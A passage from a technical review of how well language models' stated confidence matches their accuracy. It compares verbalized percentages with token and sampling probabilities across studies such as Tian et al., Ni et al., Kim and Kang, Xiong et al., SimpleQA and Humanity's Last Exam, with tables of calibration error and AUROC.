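$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

People tend to prefer correct answers, and answers that a base model finds probable are more often correct. Suppose, as a simplification, that the reward is $a \log \pi_0(y)$ for some positive constant $a$. Then

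$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+a/\beta}.$$

The answers keep their order, but the distribution becomes sharper. With an exponent of 2.5, two answers with probabilities of 80% and 20% change to 97% and 3%.

This kind of damage is easy to undo by dividing every logit by a constant, called the temperature, which flattens the distribution. A temperature of 2.5 turns the 97% back into 80%. Kadavath and colleagues tried this value on an RLHF model that looked badly miscalibrated, and it largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They describe this as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort probabilities in ways that no temperature can correct.

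Further training does not always make calibration worse. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared the calibration of image-and-text models before and after fine-tuning, and found that it improved on more datasets than it worsened. The comparison covers fine-tuning in general, not RLHF in particular. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow requests, only in the chat format, so the format might cause some of the miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, attribute the unreliable calibration of assistant models to instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning.

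### Asking for a number

Tian and colleagues tested whether chat models' stated confidence could be better calibrated than their answer probabilities. They changed only the prompt, without fine-tuning. The five models were GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The questions were 1,000 from TriviaQA, a trivia collection; 1,000 from SciQ, which has science exam questions; and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each response matched the reference answer.

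In the one-stage prompts, the model gave its guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0 in the same reply. In the two-stage prompts, it gave the guess first, and the researchers asked for the probability in a second message. With either kind, they could ask for one, two or four guesses, each with its own probability, and they scored the guess with the highest probability. In a chain-of-thought prompt, they asked for a step-by-step explanation before the guess.

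Another prompt offered a list of phrases, from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". Tian and colleagues converted these to numbers using either a survey of what 123 people took the phrases to mean or the model's accuracy when it used each phrase on other questions from the same set.

These are the ECE scores for GPT-3.5, where lower is better:

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
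|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled probability | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| True/False probability (sampled) | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One stage, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| One stage, two guesses | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| One stage, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Two stages, one guess | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Two stages, two guesses | 0.047 | 0.169 | 0.395 |
| Two stages, four guesses | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
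| Two stages, chain of thought | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Phrases, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrases, measured accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

On TriviaQA, a single guess with a stated probability cut the ECE from 0.140 to 0.068, and two guesses lowered it to 0.050. On SciQ, one guess lowered it only from 0.256 to 0.234, but four guesses reduced it to 0.065. On TruthfulQA, the ECE was still 0.203 with four guesses. According to the paper's abstract, stated confidence often reduces ECE by about 50%. When confidence was given as a percentage, GPT-3.5's ECE fell by that much with one guess on TriviaQA and two on SciQ, but it took four guesses on TruthfulQA.

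The timing of the request also mattered. When GPT-3.5 gave one guess on SciQ and stated its probability only in a second message, the ECE was 0.340, worse than that of the sampled probability, so testing only this prompt would have reversed the conclusion about SciQ.

Tian and colleagues conclude that models express uncertainty at least as well in numbers as in words. This holds for GPT-3.5 when it lists several guesses. When it gave one guess, phrases converted to probabilities using the survey had a lower ECE than percentages on all three datasets. Phrases converted using measured accuracy had an even lower ECE on TruthfulQA, but that method, unlike plain percentages, needs questions with known answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two datasets, so their wording varied with the type of question.

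### Several guesses and chains of thought

The idea of asking for several guesses comes from psychology, where experiments found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering. Kadavath and colleagues had already found a similar effect with True/False probabilities. Their models judged an answer more accurately when the prompt also showed other sampled answers to the same question, although the benefit was smaller for long answers such as computer programs.

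Giving several guesses may also limit the confidence a model states in its first one. If only one guess can be right, their probabilities should add up to no more than 1, so a model that gives 0.3 to its second guess should give at most 0.7 to its first. A model that writes a single percentage doesn't have to account for other guesses.

Lower percentages reduce the ECE of an overconfident model even if they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better, and this seems to explain some of the gain. Tian and colleagues measured separation with their AUC, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. On TruthfulQA, asking GPT-3.5 for four guesses instead of one lowered its ECE from 0.389 to 0.203, but also lowered its AUC from 0.545 to 0.455. On SciQ, the AUC rose only from 0.744 to 0.763. These AUC figures measure separation imperfectly because they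 also depend on accuracy, and a new prompt can change the answers.

Chain of thought did not help in the same way. For GPT-3.5, it gave slightly lower errors than the two-stage prompt with one guess, but on every set it gave higher errors than the one-stage prompt with one guess. Tian and colleagues also tried putting the reasoning in a single reply, or just before the probability, and saw no noticeable improvement. This may be because an explanation usually argues for one answer, which gives the model more text in favour of its guess but no alternative to compare it with. The questions also mostly test recall, so there are few intermediate steps to check. Tian and colleagues leave open whether the result would hold for tasks that need more reasoning.

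### The other four models

The gains were less consistent outside GPT-3.5. The next table gives the ECE of the sampled probability and of the one-stage prompts.

| Model | Question set | Sampled probability | One guess | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
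| Claude 1 | SciQ | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1 | TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Claude 2 | SciQ | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Claude 2 | TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.345 | 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | SciQ | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.231 |

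Claude 1 was the clearest exception. With one guess, its stated confidence was worse calibrated than its sampled probability on both SciQ and TruthfulQA. Its AUC on TriviaQA also fell from 0.915 to 0.839, so its percentages were less useful for deciding which answers to trust. Claude 2 did much better, which suggests that the ability to state calibrated confidence can change a lot between versions of a model.

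Llama 2's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy than its answer probabilities were, with a lower ECE on all three datasets. But it was less useful for separating right answers from wrong ones on TriviaQA and SciQ. With one guess, AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.793 on TriviaQA and from 0.707 to 0.648 on SciQ.

On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than its sampled probability but had a slightly worse Brier score, which also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues report Brier scores only after temperature scaling, which uses some labelled questions to fit one constant that makes all the confidences more or less extreme. After scaling, the sampled probability had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.081 to 0.088 for the stated versions. Its ECE was still worse, at 0.067 compared with 0.034 to 0.051.

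### A baseline of ten samples

Tian and colleagues compared the stated confidence of five models with probabilities estimated by sampling over ten runs, not with token probabilities. They estimated the True/False probability by sampling too. One of the paper's captions nevertheless calls the baseline "log probabilities", and later papers repeat the mistake. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) describes the baseline as coming directly from token-level probabilities. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) cites Tian and colleagues as showing that stated confidence is better calibrated than "raw, conditional token probabilities".

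The results therefore show that stated confidence was often better calibrated than a model's consistency over ten runs. They don't show that it would have been better calibrated than the token probability of the same answer. Either could have been better, because sampling avoids the problem of one answer having many wordings but has other problems.

Probabilities estimated from ten samples can only be multiples of 10%, and they vary by chance. An answer with a true probability of 70% appears five times or fewer in about 15% of such trials. This was probably not the main reason for the poor baseline, since using 20 samples for GPT-3.5 brought no meaningful improvement. Estimates of 100%, which occur when all ten answers are identical, are harder to correct. Temperature scaling raises each probability to a power and then rescales the results to add up to one, so a probability of exactly 1 doesn't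 change. Token probabilities rarely reach exactly 1, so temperature scaling could have adjusted them.

The default sampling settings also put the Claude models' baseline at a disadvantage. Tian and colleagues used each company's defaults, and Claude's sampled each token only from the most probable tokens that together make up about 70% of the distribution. If one token has a probability of 75%, the model picks it every time. The ten samples then agree more often than they would if drawn from the full distribution, which makes the sampled probability look more overconfident.

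Each method also produced its own answers. The sampled probability was for the most common of ten answers, and the four-guess percentage was for the guess the model rated highest. Differences in ECE therefore partly reflect differences in the answers, unlike in the GPT-3 study, where every method assigned confidence to the same answers.

### A comparison with actual token probabilities

In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) used real token probabilities and favoured them over stated confidence. They tested two small open chat models and two versions of GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google. They then gave the GPT-3.5 models two kinds of questions about celebrities' families. The more common kind, called Parent, included questions like "Who is A's mother?", and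 the less common kind, called Child, included questions like "Name a child of B", where B is a celebrity's parent.

The prompt told the models to write "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer, not a percentage. Ni and colleagues counted how often "certain" went with a right answer or "uncertain" with a wrong one. To get the same labels from token probabilities, they averaged the log probabilities of the answer's tokens and labeled the answer "certain" if the average was above a threshold. They chose the threshold that worked best on 20% of the questions in each set.

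The last column below is a simple check calculated from the models' accuracy. It shows the score from giving every answer the same label, whichever label does better.

| Model | Question set | Stated label matches | Token label matches | Same label for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 45.1% | 72.5% | 70.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 62.6% | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Natural Questions | 51.8% | 65.5% | 59.8% |
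| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Natural Questions | 52.5% | 67.4% | 57.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Parent | 64.2% | 68.5% | 54.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Parent | 62.0% | 76.7% | 57.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Child | 72.4% | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Child | 68.0% | 88.2% | 86.8% |

Token probability outperformed stated confidence in every comparison, and by a larger margin on the less common questions. For ChatGPT, the margin grew from 14.7 percentage points on Parent to 20.2 on Child. Ni and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities indicate very clearly what the models do not know about unfamiliar subjects.

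The results in the last column weaken that conclusion. ChatGPT got only 13% of the Child questions right, and the fitted threshold marked 93% of its answers uncertain. Marking all of them uncertain would have scored 86.8%, only 1.4 points below token probability. Stated confidence had no fitted threshold, and ChatGPT wrote "certain" far too often. So token probability's large lead on rare questions mostly shows that a threshold fitted to labelled questions can correct for low accuracy, which is useful but different from recognizing individual errors.

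Ni and colleagues also report the correlation between each kind of confidence and correctness, a measure that needs no threshold. On Parent, which has the more common questions, token probability had clearly higher correlations, at 0.44 and 0.58 for the two GPT-3.5 models, against 0.26 and 0.18 for stated confidence. On Child, the two were nearly tied, at 0.41 and 0.42 for token probability and 0.44 and 0.37 for stated confidence.

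The study does not directly contradict Tian and colleagues, who compared percentages with sampled answers. It compared a two-word label with a token score that nobody had tested as a percentage. Both studies found chat models overconfident when they state their confidence. Ni and colleagues also found that the label and the token score correlated only weakly across individual answers (0.13 to 0.38), so each may contain information the other lacks.

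### Newer models

Stated confidence did worse in studies from 2026 than in the 2023 study, though mostly in smaller models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt only asks for a percentage. The spread of the model's output distribution in a single run separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than stated confidence did.

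Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, use both signals together. They gave multiple-choice questions about images to five open models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and recorded the probability of each option's label along with the percentage that the model stated for it. The two often diverged, with high stated confidence alongside low token probability. The researchers combined them in a logistic regression,

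$$\hat q = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-b-\sum_j w_j \phi_j\right)}, \qquad w_j \ge 0,$$

where $\hat q$ is the estimated probability that the answer is right. The features $\phi_j$ include the token probability, the stated confidence, how closely the two agree and how far the top option is ahead of the next. Because no weight $w_j$ can be negative, stronger evidence on any feature never lowers the estimate. Dang and colleagues report a significantly lower ECE than either signal gives alone. Like the threshold of Ni and colleagues, though, the method needs labelled questions to fit the weights.

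*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared stated confidence with the token probability of each answer, which had not been possible with closed models in 2023. It used the one-stage, one-guess prompt of Tian and colleagues on five open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen3.5-9B. Across four question sets, three of them from the earlier study, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.433 for stated confidence and about 0.30 for token probability. The comparison did not include the multiple-guess prompts that had worked best for larger models.

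Whether stated confidence or token probability better separated right answers from wrong ones depended on how Kim and Kang measured token probability. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token probability scored 0.568 when the answer followed only the question, but 0.757 when it followed the prompt originally used to elicit both the answer and its stated confidence.

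## The same answer measured in different ways

The probability a model gives to an answer such as "Canberra" depends on the text before it. Studies that compared this probability with stated confidence usually changed both the text and the answers. Kim and Kang instead had each model answer each question once, using the one-stage prompt of Tian and colleagues, and kept that answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. They then changed only the text before the answer and recalculated the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

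### One answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang call the text before the answer the scoring context. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model answered "Canberra" with a stated probability of 0.9. That 0.9 never changes, but the token probability of "Canberra" can come from any of these contexts:

| Context | What the prompt contains | How the reply begins |
|---|---|---|
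| Bare question | The question, then "Answer:" | Canberra |
| Moved label | The question alone | Answer: Canberra |
| Original prompt | A request for a short guess and its probability, then the question | Guess: Canberra |

The model produced its answer only in the original prompt. The main test used five open chat models on four question sets (TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and one covering four MMLU subjects), giving 20 settings, each pairing one model with one question set.

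The average ECE of the token probability was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) and the original prompt (0.308), but ECE changed a lot within individual settings. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. It was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the original prompt, so which context gives better calibration depends on how often the model is right. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in eight of the ten settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%.

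These changes also affect the comparison with stated confidence. Ignoring which signal was ahead, the gap in ECE between the two signals averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and switching to the original prompt changed it by 0.287. The gap in AUROC averaged 0.145 and changed by 0.189. Under each metric, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting a change only when the 95% interval for the gap excluded zero in both contexts.

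### Why the ranking changes

AUROC rose in all 20 settings, from an average of 0.568 to 0.757. A new context that raised every token probability in proportion would not have caused this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

An invented example shows how the order can change. A chat model may tend to answer a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word reply is improbable even when the model has no doubt about the fact. Suppose a correct one-word answer gets 5% for this reason, and a wrong answer to another question gets 20% because that question invites a short reply. After an instruction to be brief, the two might get 95% and 60%. Kim and Kang do not establish that this is the cause, but it fits their test of which part of the prompt matters. They added the parts of the original prompt one at a time and measured the AUROC of the token probability with each of two labels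 before the answer:

| Prompt | Label "Answer:" | Label "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Request for a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
| Original prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full original prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the rise came with the request for a short guess. Asking for a probability barely changed the ranking with one label and made it slightly worse with the other. Kim and Kang also ran a multiple-choice version, in which even the simplest prompt required a one-letter reply. In that version, the AUROC gap changed by only 0.043 on average, and which signal was better never changed.

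The headline figure of 0.287 therefore depends heavily on using a bare question as the baseline. When the baseline was the request for a short guess, switching to the original prompt moved the gap by 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and no setting showed a clear change in which signal was better.

The original prompt also has an advantage because the model chose its answer after that prompt. To measure this advantage, Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess prompt. The two sets had nearly equal token probabilities after the bare question, but after the original prompt, the answers it had produced had token probabilities 0.187 higher than the second set. The token probability ranked the second set best after the short-guess prompt, with an AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.730 after the original prompt. When a model uses the token probability to decide whether to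 give its own answer, Kim and Kang recommend measuring it after the prompt that produced the answer.

A correction fitted in one context does not transfer to another. The researchers fitted a curve that turned token probabilities into calibrated ones after the original prompt. When they applied it after the bare question, the Brier score was 0.124 worse than with a curve fitted after the bare question. A threshold like the one Ni and colleagues fitted would have the same problem if the prompt changed.

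Requiring answers to match the reference exactly, rather than just contain it, also changed the ECE gap, by 0.181 with the bare question but only 0.005 with the original prompt. Other ways of computing calibration error changed the gap by at most 0.027.

The effect was no smaller in four larger chat models. For Qwen2.5-72B, the change of context moved the gap by 0.337 in ECE and 0.288 in AUROC. The effect was weaker in base models, where the token probability's AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. This is expected if chat habits cause much of the effect, but three of the five base models failed to follow the requested format so often that most of their answers had to be dropped.

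### The earlier disagreement

Tian and colleagues favoured stated confidence, while Ni and colleagues favoured token probability. Kim and Kang checked where these and ten other studies had obtained their probabilities. Ni and colleagues read theirs under a prompt that also asked the model to say whether it was certain. Tian and colleagues appear to have sampled answers to the plain question, though their paper does not say so explicitly. If only ranking mattered, each choice would have helped the signal that the study favoured.

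Context probably explains only part of the disagreement. The two studies also measured confidence in different ways, and Tian and colleagues relied mainly on ECE, which context does not consistently affect. The studies could have disagreed even if they had tested the same models on the same questions, and neither shows which signal is better in general.

Kim and Kang's averages do not settle the question either, because their main models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters and stated confidence may be more informative in stronger models. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-5.2's stated confidence and 0.74 for the much smaller Qwen3-30B, on a partly different set of questions. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise found that larger models' stated confidence varied less with the wording of the request.

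Closed models are hard to test in this way because Kim and Kang's design needs the probability of a chosen answer after any text. This is true even when the probabilities of the tokens a model has just written are available, as they were for GPT-4o mini in *I-CALM* (2026).

They also did not test models that reason before answering. In such models, the reasoning becomes part of the context, and *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) points out that a wrong answer can be highly probable after a wrong line of reasoning.

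### Answers supplied by the researchers

Stated confidence has measurement problems of its own. In a separate test, Kim and Kang placed an answer after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability, without telling it who had written the answer. Each row below compares the confidence given to two answers to the same question:

| First answer | Second answer | First minus second |
|---|---|---|
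| Reference answer | Another accepted wording (TriviaQA only) | +0.114 |
| Reference answer | Another model's wrong answer | +0.056 |
| The model's own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | +0.044 |
| Reference answer | The model's own wrong answer | −0.008 |

Rewording a correct answer changed stated confidence twice as much as replacing it with a plausible wrong one. The models stated more confidence in the reference answer than in another model's wrong answer in only 32% of pairs, the same confidence in 46%, and less in 22%. On TriviaQA, they stated more confidence in the wording that was closer to how they answer themselves.

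However, the comparison of right and wrong answers is a hard test, because it includes only questions that another model got wrong. The rated model's own accuracy on those questions was 24%, and a model that does not know the right answer has little reason to prefer it. When the supplied answer belonged to a different question, average confidence fell to 0.183, so the models did not simply accept whatever they were given.

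Stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.702 even though it barely separates right answers from wrong ones here, because AUROC mostly compares answers to different questions. A model can score fairly well by stating less confidence on hard questions, whatever it answers. The same ambiguity affected the GPT-3 experiment.

Seo, Lim and Kim (2026) go further in *ADVICE*, arguing that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer. They gave Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B a series of different answers to each question and recorded the probability of each confidence level the model could write. They compared these distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that do not overlap. Most values were close to 0, with a long tail of larger ones. In another test, they replaced the answer with meaningless padding, and the models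 whose results they show still stated high confidence.

To test whether this causes overconfidence, Seo and colleagues fine-tuned models on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same TriviaQA question. The training rewarded models for giving the two answers different confidence distributions, for being more confident in the right one, and for the two confidences summing to 1. Gemma's ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.062 on TriviaQA and from 0.210 to 0.056 on MMLU, which was not in the training data. Its AUROC on MMLU rose from 0.501 to 0.659. After training, replacing the answer with padding sharply lowered stated confidence.

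The requirement that the pair add up to 1 could reduce overconfidence by itself, since it pulls average confidence towards 50%. Seo and colleagues tested the parts separately. A Gemma model trained only to keep its question-answering ability had an ECE of 0.230 on TriviaQA and 0.225 on MMLU. Adding just the reward for different distributions cut these to 0.086 and 0.132. That is good evidence that ignoring the answer contributes to overconfidence. Their stronger claim, that this is the primary cause, rests on three models of similar size.

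"Nearly independent" also needs qualifying, because confidence fell so far for answers to the wrong question. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes stated confidence as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. This could explain why a plausible answer gets a high number whether or not it is true.

### Whose answer it is

A chat model's confidence also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested six chat models and their base versions on MMLU. They first measured how much the chat format contributes to the miscalibration of answer probabilities. Instruction tuning raised ECE by an average of 13.1 percentage points without the format, and the format added another 2.7.

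They then presented each of the four options either as the model's earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Stated percentages were 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own, and phrases such as "high", converted to numbers, were 27 points higher. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with differences of 11 and 22 points. One would expect the opposite if the stated confidence mainly reflected a tendency to please the user.

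Confidence was too high in both cases. The four percentages should add up to 100%, but their total averaged at least 135% for answers from the user and 198% for answers presented as the model's own. Wang and Stengel-Eskin illustrate the same inconsistency with a model that gives 90% confidence to each of two birth years for the same person.

The researchers suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for confidence. This improved calibration without training, but mostly by lowering the confidence scores, since they still did little to distinguish correct options from incorrect ones. The researchers call the effect "ownership bias", but ownership may not fully explain it. In the percentage test, one version of the question used the words "your answer" and the other used "the answer", so the wording changed along with the apparent author. Kim and Kang also found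 a small preference for a model's own wrong answers when those answers were not attributed to anyone, which suggests that part of the effect comes from what the model already favours.

### The choice of scale

The range of numbers a prompt allows can also affect the result. Dai and Wang asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini gave "100" for 68% of its answers and was right on 79% of those. When a model uses so few values, its ECE becomes especially sensitive to the choice of bins.

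Changing the range of the confidence scale did not make the models' ratings more spread out. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the ratings clustered even closer to the top. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of responses fell clearly outside the range, and most were still multiples of five.

Dai and Wang judged each scale mainly by a ratio that is 0 when confidence carries no information about correctness and 1 when it captures all the information available from the model's performance on the task. For GPT-5.2, the ratio fell from 0.92 to 0.69 when the scale ran from 60 to 100 instead of 0 to 100. Some of that drop may come from how they processed the responses. They rescaled every range to run from 0 to 1, then counted confidence as high if it was above a fixed cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. A response of "95" becomes 0.95 on the usual scale but 0.875 on the shorter one, so the same response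 can stop counting as high.

A scale from 0 to 20 gave the best ratio for all six models and for a smaller model added as a check. The gains over a scale from 0 to 100 were modest: the ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini. For GPT-5.2, the gain on MMLU was the same at three sampling temperatures and with two other wordings of the prompt.

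## Overconfidence in stated percentages

The high, round numbers that Dai and Wang found in 2026 were just as common in older models. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked five models to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was correct. Most of the stated percentages were between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and the models' accuracy was much lower than these percentages.

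The eight question sets included arithmetic word problems, dates, object counting, sports, professional law and business ethics. These are each model's average scores with the plainest prompt, which asked only for an answer and a confidence:

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

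GPT-4 had about a third of GPT-3's expected calibration error, but its stated confidence was still a poor guide to which answers were wrong. Xiong and colleagues conclude that calibration improves as models become more capable. Part of that improvement comes from higher accuracy alone. If a model always states 80% to 100%, its calibration error falls as it gets more questions right, even if its stated confidence gets no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

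When GPT-4 answered problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, directly, its ECE was 0.310 and its AUROC was 0.810. When it reasoned step by step first, it got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE fell to 0.064, the share of answers it got wrong. But because its stated confidence never varied, its AUROC fell to 0.5, and the percentages could no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

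### Prompts that reduce the error

Xiong and colleagues tried four other prompts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on five of the question sets. One asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked for several guesses, as Tian and colleagues had done. In "self-probing", the model judged its answer in a separate chat session, where the question called it a "possible answer". The "multi-step" prompt asked for a confidence $C_i$ in each of $n$ reasoning steps, and the researchers multiplied them:

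$$C = \prod_{i=1}^{n} C_i.$$

If a model states 95% confidence in each of five steps, multiplying those figures gives an overall confidence of 77%. At the same confidence per step, a longer solution always gets a lower overall figure, so multiplying reduces overconfidence whether or not the model has noticed an error.

The prompts generally lowered the ECE, though by less for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, and none was best on every question set. Self-probing helped GPT-4 most consistently, and asking for several guesses worked best for GPT-3.5. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense later found that chat models state more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own earlier reply, which fits the success of self-probing.

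Step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's average ECE over the five sets from 0.413 to 0.250, but raised its AUROC only from 0.561 to 0.564. The reasoning made the answers more accurate but did not change the stated percentages.

### Agreement among five samples

Xiong and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones better when they ignored GPT-3.5's stated percentages. They asked it each question five times and used the share of replies that agreed as the confidence. On GSM8K, this raised AUROC from 0.548 to 0.927.

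They tested three ways of getting varied replies: repeating the same prompt, rewording the question, and adding a misleading hint such as "I think the answer might be ...". The hints are based on the idea that people are harder to talk out of an answer they are sure of. The table gives averages over five question sets for GPT-3.5; the first row is calculated from the published scores for each set.

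| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, plain prompt | 0.413 | 0.561 |
| Stated, step-by-step reasoning | 0.250 | 0.564 |
| Stated, several guesses | 0.178 | 0.652 |
| Agreement, same prompt five times | 0.187 | 0.730 |
| Agreement, misleading hints | 0.173 | 0.696 |
| Agreement, reworded questions | 0.243 | 0.692 |

Xiong and colleagues say that agreement among samples "consistently" outperforms stated confidence. That claim is too strong when it comes to calibration. A single reply with several guesses had a slightly lower average ECE than agreement over five repeats of the same prompt. Rewording the question raised the ECE on GSM8K from 0.101 to 0.352. The advantage in AUROC is more convincing, but it varies a lot by task. Repeating the prompt raised AUROC from 0.522 to 0.656 on professional law, but only from 0.598 to 0.608 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions.

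Agreement between sampled replies is probably a better sign of correctness on mathematics problems than on yes-or-no questions, partly because mistakes in mathematics can lead to many different numbers, so wrong answers tend to disagree. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so mistaken replies all match. Sampling five replies also takes five times as much computation as generating one. Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13 samples and found that the gains levelled off.

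They also combined the two signals by weighting each reply by its stated confidence. Suppose three replies give answer A at 90% and two give answer B at 60%. Counting replies gives A a confidence of 60%, and weighting gives it 270/390, or 69%. With GPT-4, weighting left the average AUROC unchanged at 0.669, but AUROC rose from 0.563 to 0.844 on business ethics and fell from 0.844 to 0.410 on GSM8K.

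Another method, Pair-Rank, had the lowest average ECE for GPT-4, at 0.069, compared with 0.120 for simple agreement. It finds the set of probabilities that best explains the order in which the model lists its guesses in each of the five replies, without using the percentages the model states.

### OpenAI's SimpleQA

The 2023 models are out of date, but OpenAI found the same pattern a year later. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Each question has one indisputable answer. They asked four OpenAI models for a best guess and a percentage for their confidence in it, then plotted accuracy against stated confidence.

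Accuracy rose with stated confidence in all four models, so the percentages were somewhat informative, but accuracy was well below the stated confidence. The larger models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, were better calibrated than their "mini" versions.

Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. For o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched accuracy. It was therefore well calibrated even though the model's stated percentages were too high, but measuring it took 100 replies per question. The plots of stated confidence and answer frequency are not strictly comparable, because they use different bins and the second covers only the most frequent answers.

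A prompt that asks for a best guess and a confidence percentage also makes a model give both when it would normally decline to answer. In the ordinary SimpleQA test, which allows declining, Claude 3 Haiku left 75% of the questions unanswered and GPT-4o only 1%.

Later studies using the same kind of request found similar results. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) tested models on questions about software development and found that accuracy increased with stated confidence but fell short of it in every model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured* (2026) used SimpleQA's prompt on several model families, all of which tended to state high confidence in wrong answers. When models said outright that they did not know, their percentages were almost always near zero, so the number added little to what they had already said.

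### Humanity's Last Exam

The most extreme figures come from a much harder test, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected its 2,500 questions from academics and other specialists, mostly at graduate level or on very narrow topics. Following SimpleQA's method, they asked each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. They report a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than in the ECE.

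The eight models in the launch table answered 3% to 13% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors of 73% to 89%. GPT-4o had the highest calibration error and got 2.7% of the questions right. If its confidence exceeded its accuracy in every bin, its average stated confidence must have been between 82% and 92%.

These figures exaggerate how overconfident the models would be on ordinary questions, because Phan and colleagues tried each question on several leading models before human review and rejected it if the models could answer it. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on a test built this way. Suppose it states 80% confidence for 1,000 answers and gets 200 of them wrong. A test made up of only those 200 questions would show 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect is strongest for the models used to filter the questions and weaker for later models, which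 make somewhat different mistakes.

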